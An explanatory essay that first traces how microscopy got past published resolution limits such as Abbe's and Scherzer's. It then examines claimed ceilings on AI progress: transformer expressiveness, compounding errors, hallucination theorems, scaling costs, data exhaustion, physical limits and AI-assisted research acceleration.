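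None of this moves the cutoff at 2NA/λ. Lvovsky and colleagues stress that no measurement of passively collected far-field light, including mode sorting, can recover frequencies above it, except for what leaks through because the object is finite in size. Sorting mainly makes better use of the weak high frequencies below the cutoff, and there it can't do better than deconvolution of a noise-free image would. For fluorescent labels that can be switched on and off, PALM already avoids Rayleigh's curse by imaging nearby points at different times. Sorting is more attractive for stars, because they can't be switched on and off.

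### What a neural network adds

Many laboratories now sharpen images with neural networks. Each network trains on pairs of images of the same thing, one blurred and one sharp, and adjusts its internal numbers until its output for the blurred image resembles the sharp one. It then processes blurred images that have no sharp version. The results often contain detail finer than the cutoff.

Bayes' rule explains where that detail comes from:

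P(object | image) ∝ P(image | object) × P(object).

If two objects differ only at frequencies above the cutoff, they produce the same image, so the first factor on the right is equal for both. Only the second factor, the prior, can make one more probable than the other. In a neural network, the prior comes from the training images. Starshynov, Weimar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model-free estimation of the Cramér-Rao bound for deep-learning microscopy in complex media* that networks often pass Abbe's limit by using prior information about the object.

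This works well when the specimen resembles the training images. But suppose an image shows a slightly thick line, which could be one filament or two lying 80 nm apart. If 99 per cent of such lines in the training images were single filaments, the network will draw a single filament almost every time. If a biologist then gives the cells a drug that makes filaments pair up, the network will still draw single filaments, and they will look just as sharp as before. The network is least reliable when the specimen contains something new, which is often what the experiment is meant to find.

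In 2020, Vegard Antun and colleagues tested six networks for medical scans, where the scanner also leaves part of the data unmeasured. With some of the networks, imperceptible changes to the input produced obvious false structures. Some also blurred or lost small details that the researchers had added to the scans. Lvovsky and colleagues describe a more encouraging experiment, in which a network reconstructed images from the strengths of 441 spatial modes. It trained on rectangles, lines, ellipses and similar random shapes, then reproduced the logo of the University of Oxford with twice the usual resolution. This network had much better data than a blurred picture provides, and less to fill in.

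A network can also estimate its own uncertainty. In 2018 Martin Weigert and colleagues trained networks to give a range of likely brightnesses for each pixel instead of a single value. They also trained several networks on the same data and marked where their results disagreed. Such disagreement is a useful warning, but networks trained on the same images share the same prior and can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

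The Cramér-Rao bound provides a stricter test when the task is to measure one quantity instead of drawing a picture. Starshynov and colleagues hid a small reflecting target behind a flowing suspension of white particles in glycerol. In one series, only about 1.5 per cent of the light would cross the suspension without scattering, and the camera recorded speckle with no visible target. Neural networks had to find the target's position from a single frame. No formula gives the probability of each speckle pattern, so the team estimated the bound from the recorded images. They converted the pixel values into nearly independent components and measured how each component's distribution changed when the target moved.

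The bound came to 5.0 μm, and an ordinary image-recognition network approached it. This is good evidence that the network used nearly all the information in the light. However, its estimates were shifted by an amount that depended on the target's position. Giving the network each pixel's coordinates greatly reduced the shift without increasing the scatter.

Early in training, three of the four network designs appeared to beat the bound. They gave the same position, the centre of the field, for every image, so their estimates had no scatter. The bound applies only to unbiased estimates, so these results did not violate it. An image-sharpening network that always draws the kinds of structure it was trained on can look very precise for the same reason.

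### Einstein from noise

A prior can even produce a picture from no data. In 2009 Maxim Shatsky and colleagues generated 1,000 images of pure noise and used a portrait of Albert Einstein as a template. Software shifted each image to where it best matched the portrait. When the researchers averaged the shifted images, Einstein's face appeared.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each image has 10,000 pixels of random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the software tries 1,000 positions that are different enough to count as independent. The score for how well the noise matches the portrait at each position is a random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 1,000 such scores is typically about 3.2. Each image, shifted to its best-matching position, therefore contains a trace of the portrait with a strength of about 3.2, and averaging leaves that trace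 unchanged. The rest of the noise starts with a total strength of √10,000 = 100, and averaging 1,000 images reduces it to 100/√1,000 ≈ 3.2, the same strength as the portrait. With 100,000 images, the portrait would be ten times as strong as the remaining noise, so collecting more data makes the false result more convincing.

Cryo-electron microscopy works in much the same way, by matching very noisy images to a model and averaging them. In 2013 Richard Henderson argued that a published map of a surface protein from HIV had probably arisen in the same way as Einstein's portrait. The researchers who published the map disagreed.

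Cryo-EM groups now commonly split their images in half and build a separate model from each half. They start from a blurred template, so that it can't supply fine detail to both models, and they trust only the detail on which the two agree. Another check is to replace the fine detail in the raw images with noise and repeat the analysis, because any fine detail in the new model must then have come from the software.

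## What the microscopy cases have in common

The table compares the main ways around a published limit. Each delay runs from the year someone published the limit to the year an instrument first showed finer detail than the limit allowed. Cryo-EM improved gradually, so its delay ends with the first map at atomic resolution.

| Limit | Way round it | Assumption given up | Delay (years) | Price | What binds now |
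|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbe, 1873 | Electron microscope, 1933 | The waves are light | 60 | Vacuum, thin specimens | Damage; in crystals, atomic vibration |
| Abbe, 1873 | Near-field probe, 1982 | Only far-field light counts | 109 | Surfaces only, slow scans | Size of the hole or tip |
| Abbe, 1873 | STED, 1999 | Specimen responds in proportion to the light | 126 | Intense light, labels | Bleaching, harm to cells |
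| Abbe, 1873 | Structured illumination, 2000 | Even illumination | 127 | Several pictures per image | Diffraction of the stripes |
| Abbe, 1873 | Silver superlens, 2005 | Only far-field light counts | 132 | Specimen almost touches the lens | Absorption, distance |
| Abbe, 1873 | PALM and STORM, 2006 | All details shine at once | 133 | Thousands of pictures, labels | Photons; size and number of labels |
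| Abbe, 1873 | Expansion microscopy, 2015 | Specimen keeps its size | 142 | Dead specimens | Uneven swelling |
| Abbe, 1873 | Calculation beyond the cutoff | Nothing known about the specimen | No large gain yet | Vast amounts of light, or a strong prior | Shot noise |
| Scherzer, 1936 | Correctors, 1997 and 1998 | Lenses are round | 61 and 62 | Many parts to align by computer | Chromatic aberration, atomic vibration |
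| Breedlove and Trammell, 1970 | Cryo-EM, 2020 | One molecule supplies all the data | 50 | Thousands of identical copies | Damage, specimen preparation |

In most rows, the current limit has little to do with diffraction, so a better lens would hardly help. A technique can also face several limits at once. Patwardhan and colleagues report that in cryo-EM the beam moves each water molecule by about 1 Å for every electron per square ångström, and that detectors are often only 20 to 40 per cent efficient at the finest detail they can record. Better engineering could improve the detectors, but the water's movement is a physical effect of the beam.

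### The delays

For most of the 126 years between Abbe's article and STED, nobody could have built a STED microscope, because the first laser dates from 1960, 87 years after the article. The time from a workable proposal to an instrument is more informative than the full 126 years. It was 5 years for STED, 11 for PALM (counting from Betzig's proposal of 1995), 50 for aberration correctors and 54 for near-field microscopy with light.

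STED was quick to develop because its parts already existed, while the other methods had to wait for switchable proteins, steadier probes or computer control. Someone who read Synge in 1928 or Scherzer in 1947 and correctly judged the idea sound could easily have been off by half a century about when it would work.

Disbelief probably lengthened some of these delays. According to *About Stefan Hell's research*, from the Max Planck Institute for Multidisciplinary Sciences, people considered Abbe's limit insurmountable. Hell works at the institute, so it has some interest in making the obstacle look large, and other people had published ways around the limit before him. But he did struggle for money at first, and he had no competitors. Ruska similarly recalled in *Ernst Ruska* that the difficulties of electron microscopy took a long time to overcome, so the doubters held out for longer, but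 that their doubt also kept the field uncrowded.

It is hard to say how long disbelief delayed these microscopes. Ruska went from his two-coil microscope to one that surpassed light microscopes in less than three years, so disbelief cannot have delayed him much. The refusal to fund correctors in the 1980s may have caused a longer delay.

### Three outcomes

Scherzer's theorem is the clearest case in which someone changed a condition. The theorem applies to round lenses, and correctors are not round, so it is still true. The task was still to form a sharp image with electron lenses. Near-field probes, structured illumination and STED likewise changed conditions of Abbe's limit, which still holds for the instrument he described.

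Cryo-EM researchers changed the question from what a single molecule looks like to what many copies have in common, which is usually what a biochemist wants to know. They answer it by averaging images of the copies. Patwardhan and colleagues still accept Breedlove and Trammell's conclusion about single molecules, at least for electrons.

The philosopher Radin Dardashti argues in *No-Go Theorems* (2021) that proving one goal impossible does not rule out a second goal, even if reaching the first would have achieved the second as well. In this case, an atomic image of one molecule would reveal its structure, but the structure can still be found without one.

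PALM belongs partly in both groups. It changes a condition, because the molecules shine at different times, but it also maps labels instead of the specimen itself, so it would not make Abbe's unlabelled diatoms look any sharper.

In the remaining cases, theorists found an exception to the limit, but the gains stayed small. A superlens could in principle restore all the lost detail, and a noise-free image of a finite object contains all of that detail. In practice, absorption and shot noise remove most of this advantage.

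Attempts to narrow a focused spot with lenses alone show how such a cost arises. Toraldo di Francia's filters did this by making waves nearly cancel. Physicists now call the effect superoscillation, because the light varies faster over a short distance than any of the waves in it. Suppose the field E has to be 1 at the centre of the spot and 0 at a distance δ on either side. Then

2E(0) − E(−δ) − E(δ) = 2.

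A wave with amplitude a and spatial frequency f contributes only about a(2πfδ)² to the left-hand side. The lens limits f, so as δ shrinks, the amplitudes have to grow as 1/δ² and the energy as

1/δ⁴.

Miller and Monticone conclude that the spot has no minimum size, but that most of the energy goes into the light around it. Halving the spot takes about ten times the energy, which they think may be worthwhile. A tenfold reduction would take about 10,000 times the energy, which they expect to be impractical.

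Trade-offs like these explain the outcomes better than whether a method has a theoretical limit. *Recognizing the diffraction limit* separates methods that only shift Abbe's limit, such as structured illumination, from those that break it, such as STED and PALM, which have no theoretical optical limit. Pendry's lossless superlens has no theoretical limit either, but real superlenses have barely improved on a good oil-immersion lens.

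With a strong STED beam, halving the size of the finest visible detail takes four times as much light. For a superlens or a calculation from a noisy image, the requirements grow by a larger factor with each halving.

Steeply rising requirements do not always stop progress. Cryo-EM also needs steeply more molecules as resolution gets finer, but microscopists reduced the blur enough to reach 2 or 3 Å, which is enough for most questions about proteins, before the number became impractical. The corresponding change for a superlens is a thinner slab, but the specimen then has to be even closer to it.

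Claims to have overcome a limit can also be wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues criticize papers that promote electron microscopy of biological molecules in liquid water at room temperature. Radiation damages the molecules far more in liquid water than in ice, and they drift during the exposure. In their references, Patwardhan and colleagues list one of the papers as retracted.

### Classifying a limit in advance

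All this is easier to see afterwards, but one can start judging an unbeaten limit by examining its assumptions. A table in Miller and Monticone's tutorial lists the main classes of optical limits, with the assumptions behind each and the known ways around it. Limits on focusing, for example, assume a linear medium and sources of fixed total power within a given aperture, and the listed ways around them include a larger aperture and superoscillation. Miller and Monticone say only that dropping an assumption may make it possible to surpass the limit, because some exceptions gain very little.

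A table like this can include only the assumptions that people have noticed. This matters because, according to Dardashti, an impossibility proof in physics is a contradiction between a goal and several other things: physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them, the theory or model in which the proof takes place, and sometimes background facts. Scientists must give up at least one of these, but the proof does not show which. They often give up the goal, because it is the only part that nobody has established.

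Dardashti's main example is a 1967 theorem by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula that seemed to rule out any useful way of combining two kinds of symmetry in particle physics. The theorem listed five conditions, but physicists later got around it by changing an unlisted assumption about the algebra. Abbe's list was incomplete in the same way, because he did not state his assumptions that the light was even and that the specimen responded in proportion to it.

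Dardashti therefore recommends treating an impossibility proof at first as a guide to what to try, though he accepts that the case for impossibility gets stronger as the alternatives fail. This advice is good for a theorist with time to explore but less useful to a funder, because it does not show which routes are affordable.

Combining the two approaches gives a practical test with three steps. The first is to state the task exactly and ask whether a related task would serve as well. The second is to list the assumptions behind the limit, including those built into the mathematics, and look for any known process that violates one. The third is to calculate what using that process would require and which limit would come next. The original limit is conditional if someone can change one of its assumptions in practice.

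Scherzer's theorem would have been easy to classify in 1936, because engineers could already make fields that were not round. Abbe's limit would have been harder to classify in 1873. A careful reader could have questioned the wavelength and the aperture, but nobody yet knew about electron waves or stimulated emission. The test depends on what people know when they apply it, and it cannot predict when they will learn more.

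### A case the test does not settle

The limit on superlenses is harder to classify. It assumes steady light and a material that absorbs some of it, but it doesn't establish whether there is a metal that absorbs almost none.

Miller and Monticone explain that thermodynamics rules out exactly zero loss, so a perfect superlens made of a passive material is impossible under steady light. But loss can be extremely small. A simple classical model wrongly predicts that ordinary optical glass absorbs about 90 per cent of light within a millimetre. Glass is transparent because an electron can absorb a photon only if it can move into a state with the right energy, and glass has no such state.

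A metal might be transparent for the same reason if it had a suitable gap between its conduction bands, the ranges of energy open to its mobile electrons. To work as a superlens, it would also have to keep its negative permittivity. Causality does not forbid such a material, but nobody has found one. Even a flawless crystal of an existing metal, at very low temperature, would absorb light because its electrons collide with the surface. This absorption increases as the field becomes more tightly confined, and resolving fine detail requires tight confinement. Miller and Monticone leave open whether some other fundamental reason prevents a nearly lossless metal.

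The test therefore doesn't settle whether this limit is fundamental or conditional. It shows more clearly how far the loss must fall to improve resolution. With a slab 50 nm thick, reducing the loss δ from 0.1 to 0.000001 would improve the smallest detail from 105 nm to 22 nm. That would be a useful gain, but it would not give the lens a long working distance.

### Where the decisive knowledge came from

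Most of the knowledge that got microscopes past these limits came from outside microscopy. The idea of stimulated emission came from quantum theory, and physicists had developed lasers long before Hell used them to switch molecules off. Green fluorescent protein came from a jellyfish. Computers made it possible to align correctors, average thousands of protein images and reconstruct specimens from diffraction patterns.

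Ruska did not need quantum theory to build his electron microscope, and Chemistry World's *Transforming our view of matter by transmitting electrons* confirms that he learned of the theory only afterwards. Its part is easy to exaggerate when the discovery of electron waves is presented as the opening for his work, as it is in the Nobel Prize's *Ernst Ruska*.

Microscopes sometimes helped to produce better microscopes. The scanning tunnelling microscope led to near-field scans with light. The clearest example is PALM, where the idea came from Betzig's near-field work and an important clue about how to carry it out came from the switchable protein that Moerner's group discovered by imaging single molecules, though biologists still had to engineer a suitable protein.

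Some microscopy methods also measure the instrument's faults. In ptychography, for example, the calculation recovers the shape of the beam. In fluorescence microscopy, Hell's group makes and tests its own labels, and the results can guide the design of the next ones. Microscopes probably also help improve microscopy indirectly, through computers, since chip makers use electron microscopes to inspect their circuits.

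These effects were useful but did not build on each other quickly. Thirteen years passed between Betzig's first single-molecule images and PALM. A sharper picture of a cell does little to help anyone make a better lens, a brighter dye or a metal that absorbs less light. The next improvement usually depended on people in other fields, most of whom were not trying to improve microscopes.

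## Claimed ceilings on AI and what each one assumes

Researchers have made several well-known arguments that AI systems, or at least the present kind, face a hard ceiling. Most concern large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). To write an answer, it predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts the next from the longer text. Each argument, like Abbe's, rests on assumptions that may or may not hold for the systems now in use. The comparisons with microscopes below are not the researchers' own.

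### Problems that take many steps

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all the tokens at once. Working on all the tokens at once suits parallel hardware, but the fixed number of layers limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before it produces the next token.

Suppose a text describes a ball under one of five cups and then a series of swaps, and the task is to say where the ball ends up. A person would follow the swaps in order. A transformer that has to answer immediately has the same number of layers whether there are ten swaps or 10,000.

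*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reviews proofs that such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if its gates can count how many of their inputs are on. Following the cups is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and whose circuits get deeper as the input gets longer. Such a transformer therefore cannot solve it unless the two classes are the same. Complexity theorists expect them to differ, but nobody has proved it. The proofs also cover only the case where one network must be right for inputs of every length, so a large network could follow 50 swaps perfectly without contradicting them.

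The result changes if the transformer can write out its steps before answering, called a chain of thought. After each swap, it can write down where the ball is and then read that back. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds to what a transformer can compute for an input of length n.

| Tokens of working | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most, problems that need very little memory |
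| About n | Any task like the cups, with a fixed set of states to track |
| About n² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in such a time |

The results in the last three rows assume a slightly idealized transformer and show only that suitable network weights exist. Training might not find those weights, so *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested transformers on four arithmetic problems. On the three that were inherently serial, they succeeded only with a chain of thought.

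Later theorems mostly add detail to this account. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can also track states without a chain of thought if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, so that doubling the input adds only a constant number of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰, while an unlimited chain lets them simulate any computer.

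*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes newer limits that don't depend on an unproved conjecture. In its tests, writing out intermediate steps helped only on benchmarks with inherently serial problems. It also claims that transformers provably cannot tell, at any scale, whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. That claim is too strong, because the 2020 proof it cites covers a restricted kind of transformer and extends to ordinary ones only under extra assumptions.

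The single-pass limit still holds for a single pass, just as Scherzer's theorem still holds for round lenses, but current LLMs routinely get around it by writing long chains of thought. This can be slow. For a network description of length 10,000, n² is 100 million tokens, which would take about 12 days at 100 tokens a second. An ordinary program finds the route in a fraction of a second, and many AI systems can now write and run one.

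### Errors that multiply

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that LLMs are bound to go wrong in long answers. In the form given by *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), each token has a probability e of being wrong, so the chance that all n tokens are right is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If the chance of error at each step is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 steps is right 37 per cent of the time, and one of 1,000 steps only 0.004 per cent of the time.

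This assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to repair. If the system catches and corrects 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.01 per cent, and 1,000 steps succeed 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 90 per cent of the time. The number of steps that a system completes half the time is about

n = (ln 2)/e,

or 69 steps when e is 1 per cent and 6,900 when it is 0.01 per cent. The formula sets a ceiling only if something stops e from falling, and it gives no reason why anything should.

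*Beyond Exponential Decay* replies that errors are not independent, because a transformer can look back over what it has written. It cites evidence that the error rate sometimes falls partway through an answer, and a measurement in which only about 9 per cent of tokens depended strongly on distant text. If errors mattered only at those tokens, and each had a 1 per cent chance of error, an uncorrected answer of 1,000 tokens would succeed about 40 per cent of the time (0.99⁹⁰).

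Dependence between errors can also make them harder to catch. Comparing several attempts exposes random slips, which vary between attempts, but not mistakes caused by gaps in knowledge, which recur every time. Catching 99 per cent of errors is therefore much easier when something outside the model can check the work.

*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) argues for exponential decay in a single uninterrupted run, assuming that the model's internal state has limited precision and that every step adds some uncertainty. But in the same analysis, splitting the run into segments with resets stops the uncertainty from building up, so the limit applies only to long tasks done without resets.

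METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems, measures how long a task they can complete in practice. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR also evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

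If failures come at a constant rate, as LeCun's formula assumes, a model with a 3.5-minute horizon would complete an hour-long task about seven times in a million, and one with a 16-hour horizon would do so 96 per cent of the time. The figures are therefore compatible with success falling exponentially as tasks get longer, but the failure rate has dropped about 270-fold in three years.

METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so those measurements cannot show whether the failure rate is still falling as fast as before. Most of the tasks also involve software, where a system can run its code to find mistakes, so time horizons may be shorter for work that is harder to check.

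### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

An LLM hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. In 2024 Ziwei Xu and colleagues proved that every LLM must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a slightly stronger version. Such proofs use a diagonal argument, which runs roughly as follows.

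Every possible question-answering program can be listed as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and every possible question as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The true answers can then be chosen so that every program fails. The true answer to s₁ is anything except the output of h₁, the true answer to s₂ is anything except the outputs of h₁ and h₂, and so on. Each program is then wrong on the question with its own number and on every later question, so h₅ is wrong from s₅ onwards.

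The proof is valid, but it depends on a "truth" that no program could compute. There are also some real questions that no single program can answer in every case, such as whether an arbitrary piece of software will ever stop running. Few users ask a chatbot such questions, and the theorem doesn't limit its ability to answer simple factual ones, such as what the capital of Australia is.

A program can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still make errors extremely rarely. Suppose people ask question s₁ half the time, s₂ a quarter of the time, s₃ an eighth of the time and so on. If a program is wrong on every question after the twentieth, users see an error about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small.

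The theorem is also less reassuring than it sounds. It assumes nothing about how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another, so in the worst case the training data must include nearly every question people are likely to ask. It also assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as those in the training data. Real LLMs have to generalize, and neither theorem predicts how often they will fail when they generalize.

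The impossibility proof also assumes that the program must always answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system that always abstains never hallucinates, so the useful question is how many inputs a system can answer with guaranteed correctness. For example, a system asked whether a piece of software will ever stop could run the software for an hour. It could answer "yes" if the software stops, answer "no" if it finds a proof that the software never will, and otherwise decline to answer. The system would never be wrong, but there would always be cases it could not decide.

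*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) makes the stronger claim that hallucination is intrinsic to learning agents. One of its two measures of hallucination is how far a model's probabilities depart from an ideal distribution. By that measure, a forecast of a 69 per cent chance of rain counts as a hallucination if the true chance is 70 per cent. It is easy to prove that this kind of hallucination is inevitable, but the proof has little bearing on false statements.

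Harris's theorem about noise-free images implied far higher resolution than real measurements could achieve. The hallucination theorem has the opposite weakness, because it rules out making no errors at all but not an error rate too low to matter.

### The cost of scale

In 2020 a team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found that an LLM's loss falls smoothly as its resources grow. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It roughly follows

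L = A/N^α,

where A is a constant and N is the amount of training data, the number of adjustable weights or the computing power. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, draw attention to how small the exponents are, at 0.095 for data, 0.075 for weights and 0.05 for computing. Even with a generous α of 0.1, cutting the loss tenfold takes 10¹⁰ times the resources. Averaging photons has an exponent of ½, so a tenfold gain in precision takes only a hundred times as many.

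Coveney and Succi use "wall" to mean a point where extra resources make results worse. They describe scaling as "wall-free, for now" but argue that its cost makes it unsustainable. They concede that loss differs from error, since a slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm. They also exclude models trained to reason.

That exclusion matters for one of their examples, GPT-4.5, which cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as its predecessor and improved at writing but hardly at mathematics and science. OpenAI's o3, trained to reason step by step, did far better at mathematics. GPT-4.5 is good evidence against relying on size alone, but o3 shows another way to get better results.

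Other critics object that the loss has a floor, because even a perfect reader could not predict every word a writer will choose. Allowing for the floor L₀, later measurements suggest something like

L = L₀ + B/N^⅓,

where B is another constant. In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) answer that this changes little. As the model approaches the floor, its total loss still falls very slowly, much as it would with an exponent of 0.05 to 0.1.

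Their arithmetic is right, but it includes the unavoidable part of the loss in the model's error. Under this formula, halving the avoidable part takes 2³ = 8 times the resources, while they give a factor of 1,024 for halving the whole loss at an exponent of 0.1. When the loss is already close to its unavoidable part, no amount of resources can halve it.

Better algorithms only partly offset the rising cost of improving AI. *The Scaling Paradox*, from the research organization Forethought, argues that a year of algorithmic progress cuts the cost of reaching a given quality to about a third, but that each further improvement still multiplies the cost.

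So far, the resources have multiplied too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, that makes effective compute grow about 13-fold a year. At that pace, a 1,024-fold increase takes less than three years. Halving the loss, given the exponent of 0.05 for compute, requires about a millionfold increase, which takes a little over five years.

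Small changes in loss can also accompany large changes in ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that ten times the compute adds about 15 points. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That trend shows no sign of a limit, although the scale is arbitrary and each further 15 points may again take ten times as much compute.

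### Running out of human text

Training data may run short before computing power does. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public stock of human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The estimate assumes that models keep learning mainly from such text.

Developers can instead train models on text that other models wrote. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can fail badly if each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output rather than from human text. Rare material disappears first, and eventually the output turns to nonsense, which they called model collapse. Coveney and Succi think this kind of degeneration is very likely for LLMs, but avoidable.

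A simple example shows the cause. Someone draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, estimates the curve from them, draws 100 new numbers from the estimate, and repeats the process. If they measure the spread around the sample's own average, each estimate of the variance is on average 1 per cent too small. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the original, by the same arithmetic as in LeCun's argument.

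Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, kept the old data and added the synthetic data to it. For a simple linear model, they proved that the error then stays bounded. By the kth generation, the newest batch is only 1/k of the total, so its noise adds about 1/k² to the squared error, and

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

If each new batch of model-generated data is added to the real data, the squared error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model. If each batch replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. Model collapse therefore depends on discarding the real data.

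A model can avoid collapse without learning anything new. Its unchecked output contains only what it has already learned, plus noise, but an outside check adds information. Suppose a model solves a hard mathematical problem in one attempt out of 100, and a proof verifier, a program that checks every logical step, picks out the correct attempt. Identifying that attempt takes about 6.6 bits of information (log₂ 100), which the model did not have. Training on it makes the model more likely to succeed next time.

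Running a program to see whether it works also gives a result that does not depend on the model's existing predictions. So do proof verifiers and laboratory experiments, although a verifier only checks what follows from the axioms, while an experiment can reveal something new about the world. Without such a check, training can reinforce a model's mistakes, much as software produced a portrait of Einstein from pure noise by aligning the noise to a photograph of him and averaging it.

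Outside checks have limits too. If every attempt fails, the model has no correct one to learn from, and a poorly written test can pass a faulty program. Fields such as history and business strategy have no quick check.

### Physical limits

Physics also limits computing. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how much room for progress remains. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts better software as though it were extra hardware.

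| Source of progress | Room for growth | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² | Comparison with human learning |
| Chip efficiency | 10⁶ | Least energy needed to erase a bit |
| Number of chips, energy from Earth | 10⁵ | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy supply |
| Number of chips, all the Sun's energy | 10¹⁴ | A further 10⁹ from solar power in space |

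The chip figure has the firmest basis because it rests on Landauer's limit, which follows from thermodynamics and allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Forethought assumes ten erasures per arithmetic operation, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. But Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so reversible computing, which avoids destroying it, could in principle perform more operations per joule.

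The software figure has much weaker support and could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Forethought puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations and guesses that a future model, GPT-6, would take 10²⁹ to train. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, software could improve by at least a factor of 10⁵. Forethought then multiplies this by another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution may not have found the best algorithms.

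Physical limits of this size are of little use for predicting the next few years. If training compute kept growing four- or fivefold a year, it would take 16 to 18 years to use up the 10¹¹-fold increase available from better chips and Earth's energy. Limited money and local opposition could slow that growth much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

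### Whether AI research can speed itself up

AI systems now help build their successors, and the laboratories report large effects. Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude, the company's AI model, made them about four times as productive. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

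In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. These are companies' figures about their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude leads. Producing more code also does not necessarily lead to more discoveries.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether such help could make progress accelerate without any growth in staff or computing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires

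r × u × c > 1.

Here r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. The proportional gain in research effort from one extra ECI point is u, and c is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. With c at 6.5, u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point.

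The score rose by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of this period, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. If AI now makes them four times as productive, their productivity grew by (ln 4)/16, or about 9 per cent, per point. The product is then 0.56, a little over half the value required for self-sustaining acceleration.

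This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, while one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Putting those values into the same formula gives these products:

| Gain in productivity | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
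|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1. It is probably too favourable, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and because research also needs computing power, the supply of which does not grow when engineers work faster. However, the 9 per cent figure is an average over the whole period, and they think the return is rising. They find that the feedback is not yet strong enough, but they do not rule out that it soon will be.

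Experiments may be the tightest bottleneck. In 2024, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments rather than final training runs. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, making everything else ten times faster speeds up the whole project only about 1.8 times (1/(0.5 + 0.05)). It is unclear how far extra thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues discuss only one attempt to measure this, and it was inconclusive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also stresses delay, because an improvement helps research only after it has passed through the whole development process.

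AI may also speed up only some parts of research. If a training method has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one, total compute can fall by at most half. Microscope builders had a similar problem when they corrected spherical aberration and found that chromatic aberration then set the limit. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that stall until AI can improve the next bottleneck.

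They also think acceleration is more likely to come first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Progress there could become very fast while AI systems improve much more slowly at tasks harder to judge, though a discovery in one area might help in the other.

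## Why broken limits are a biased sample

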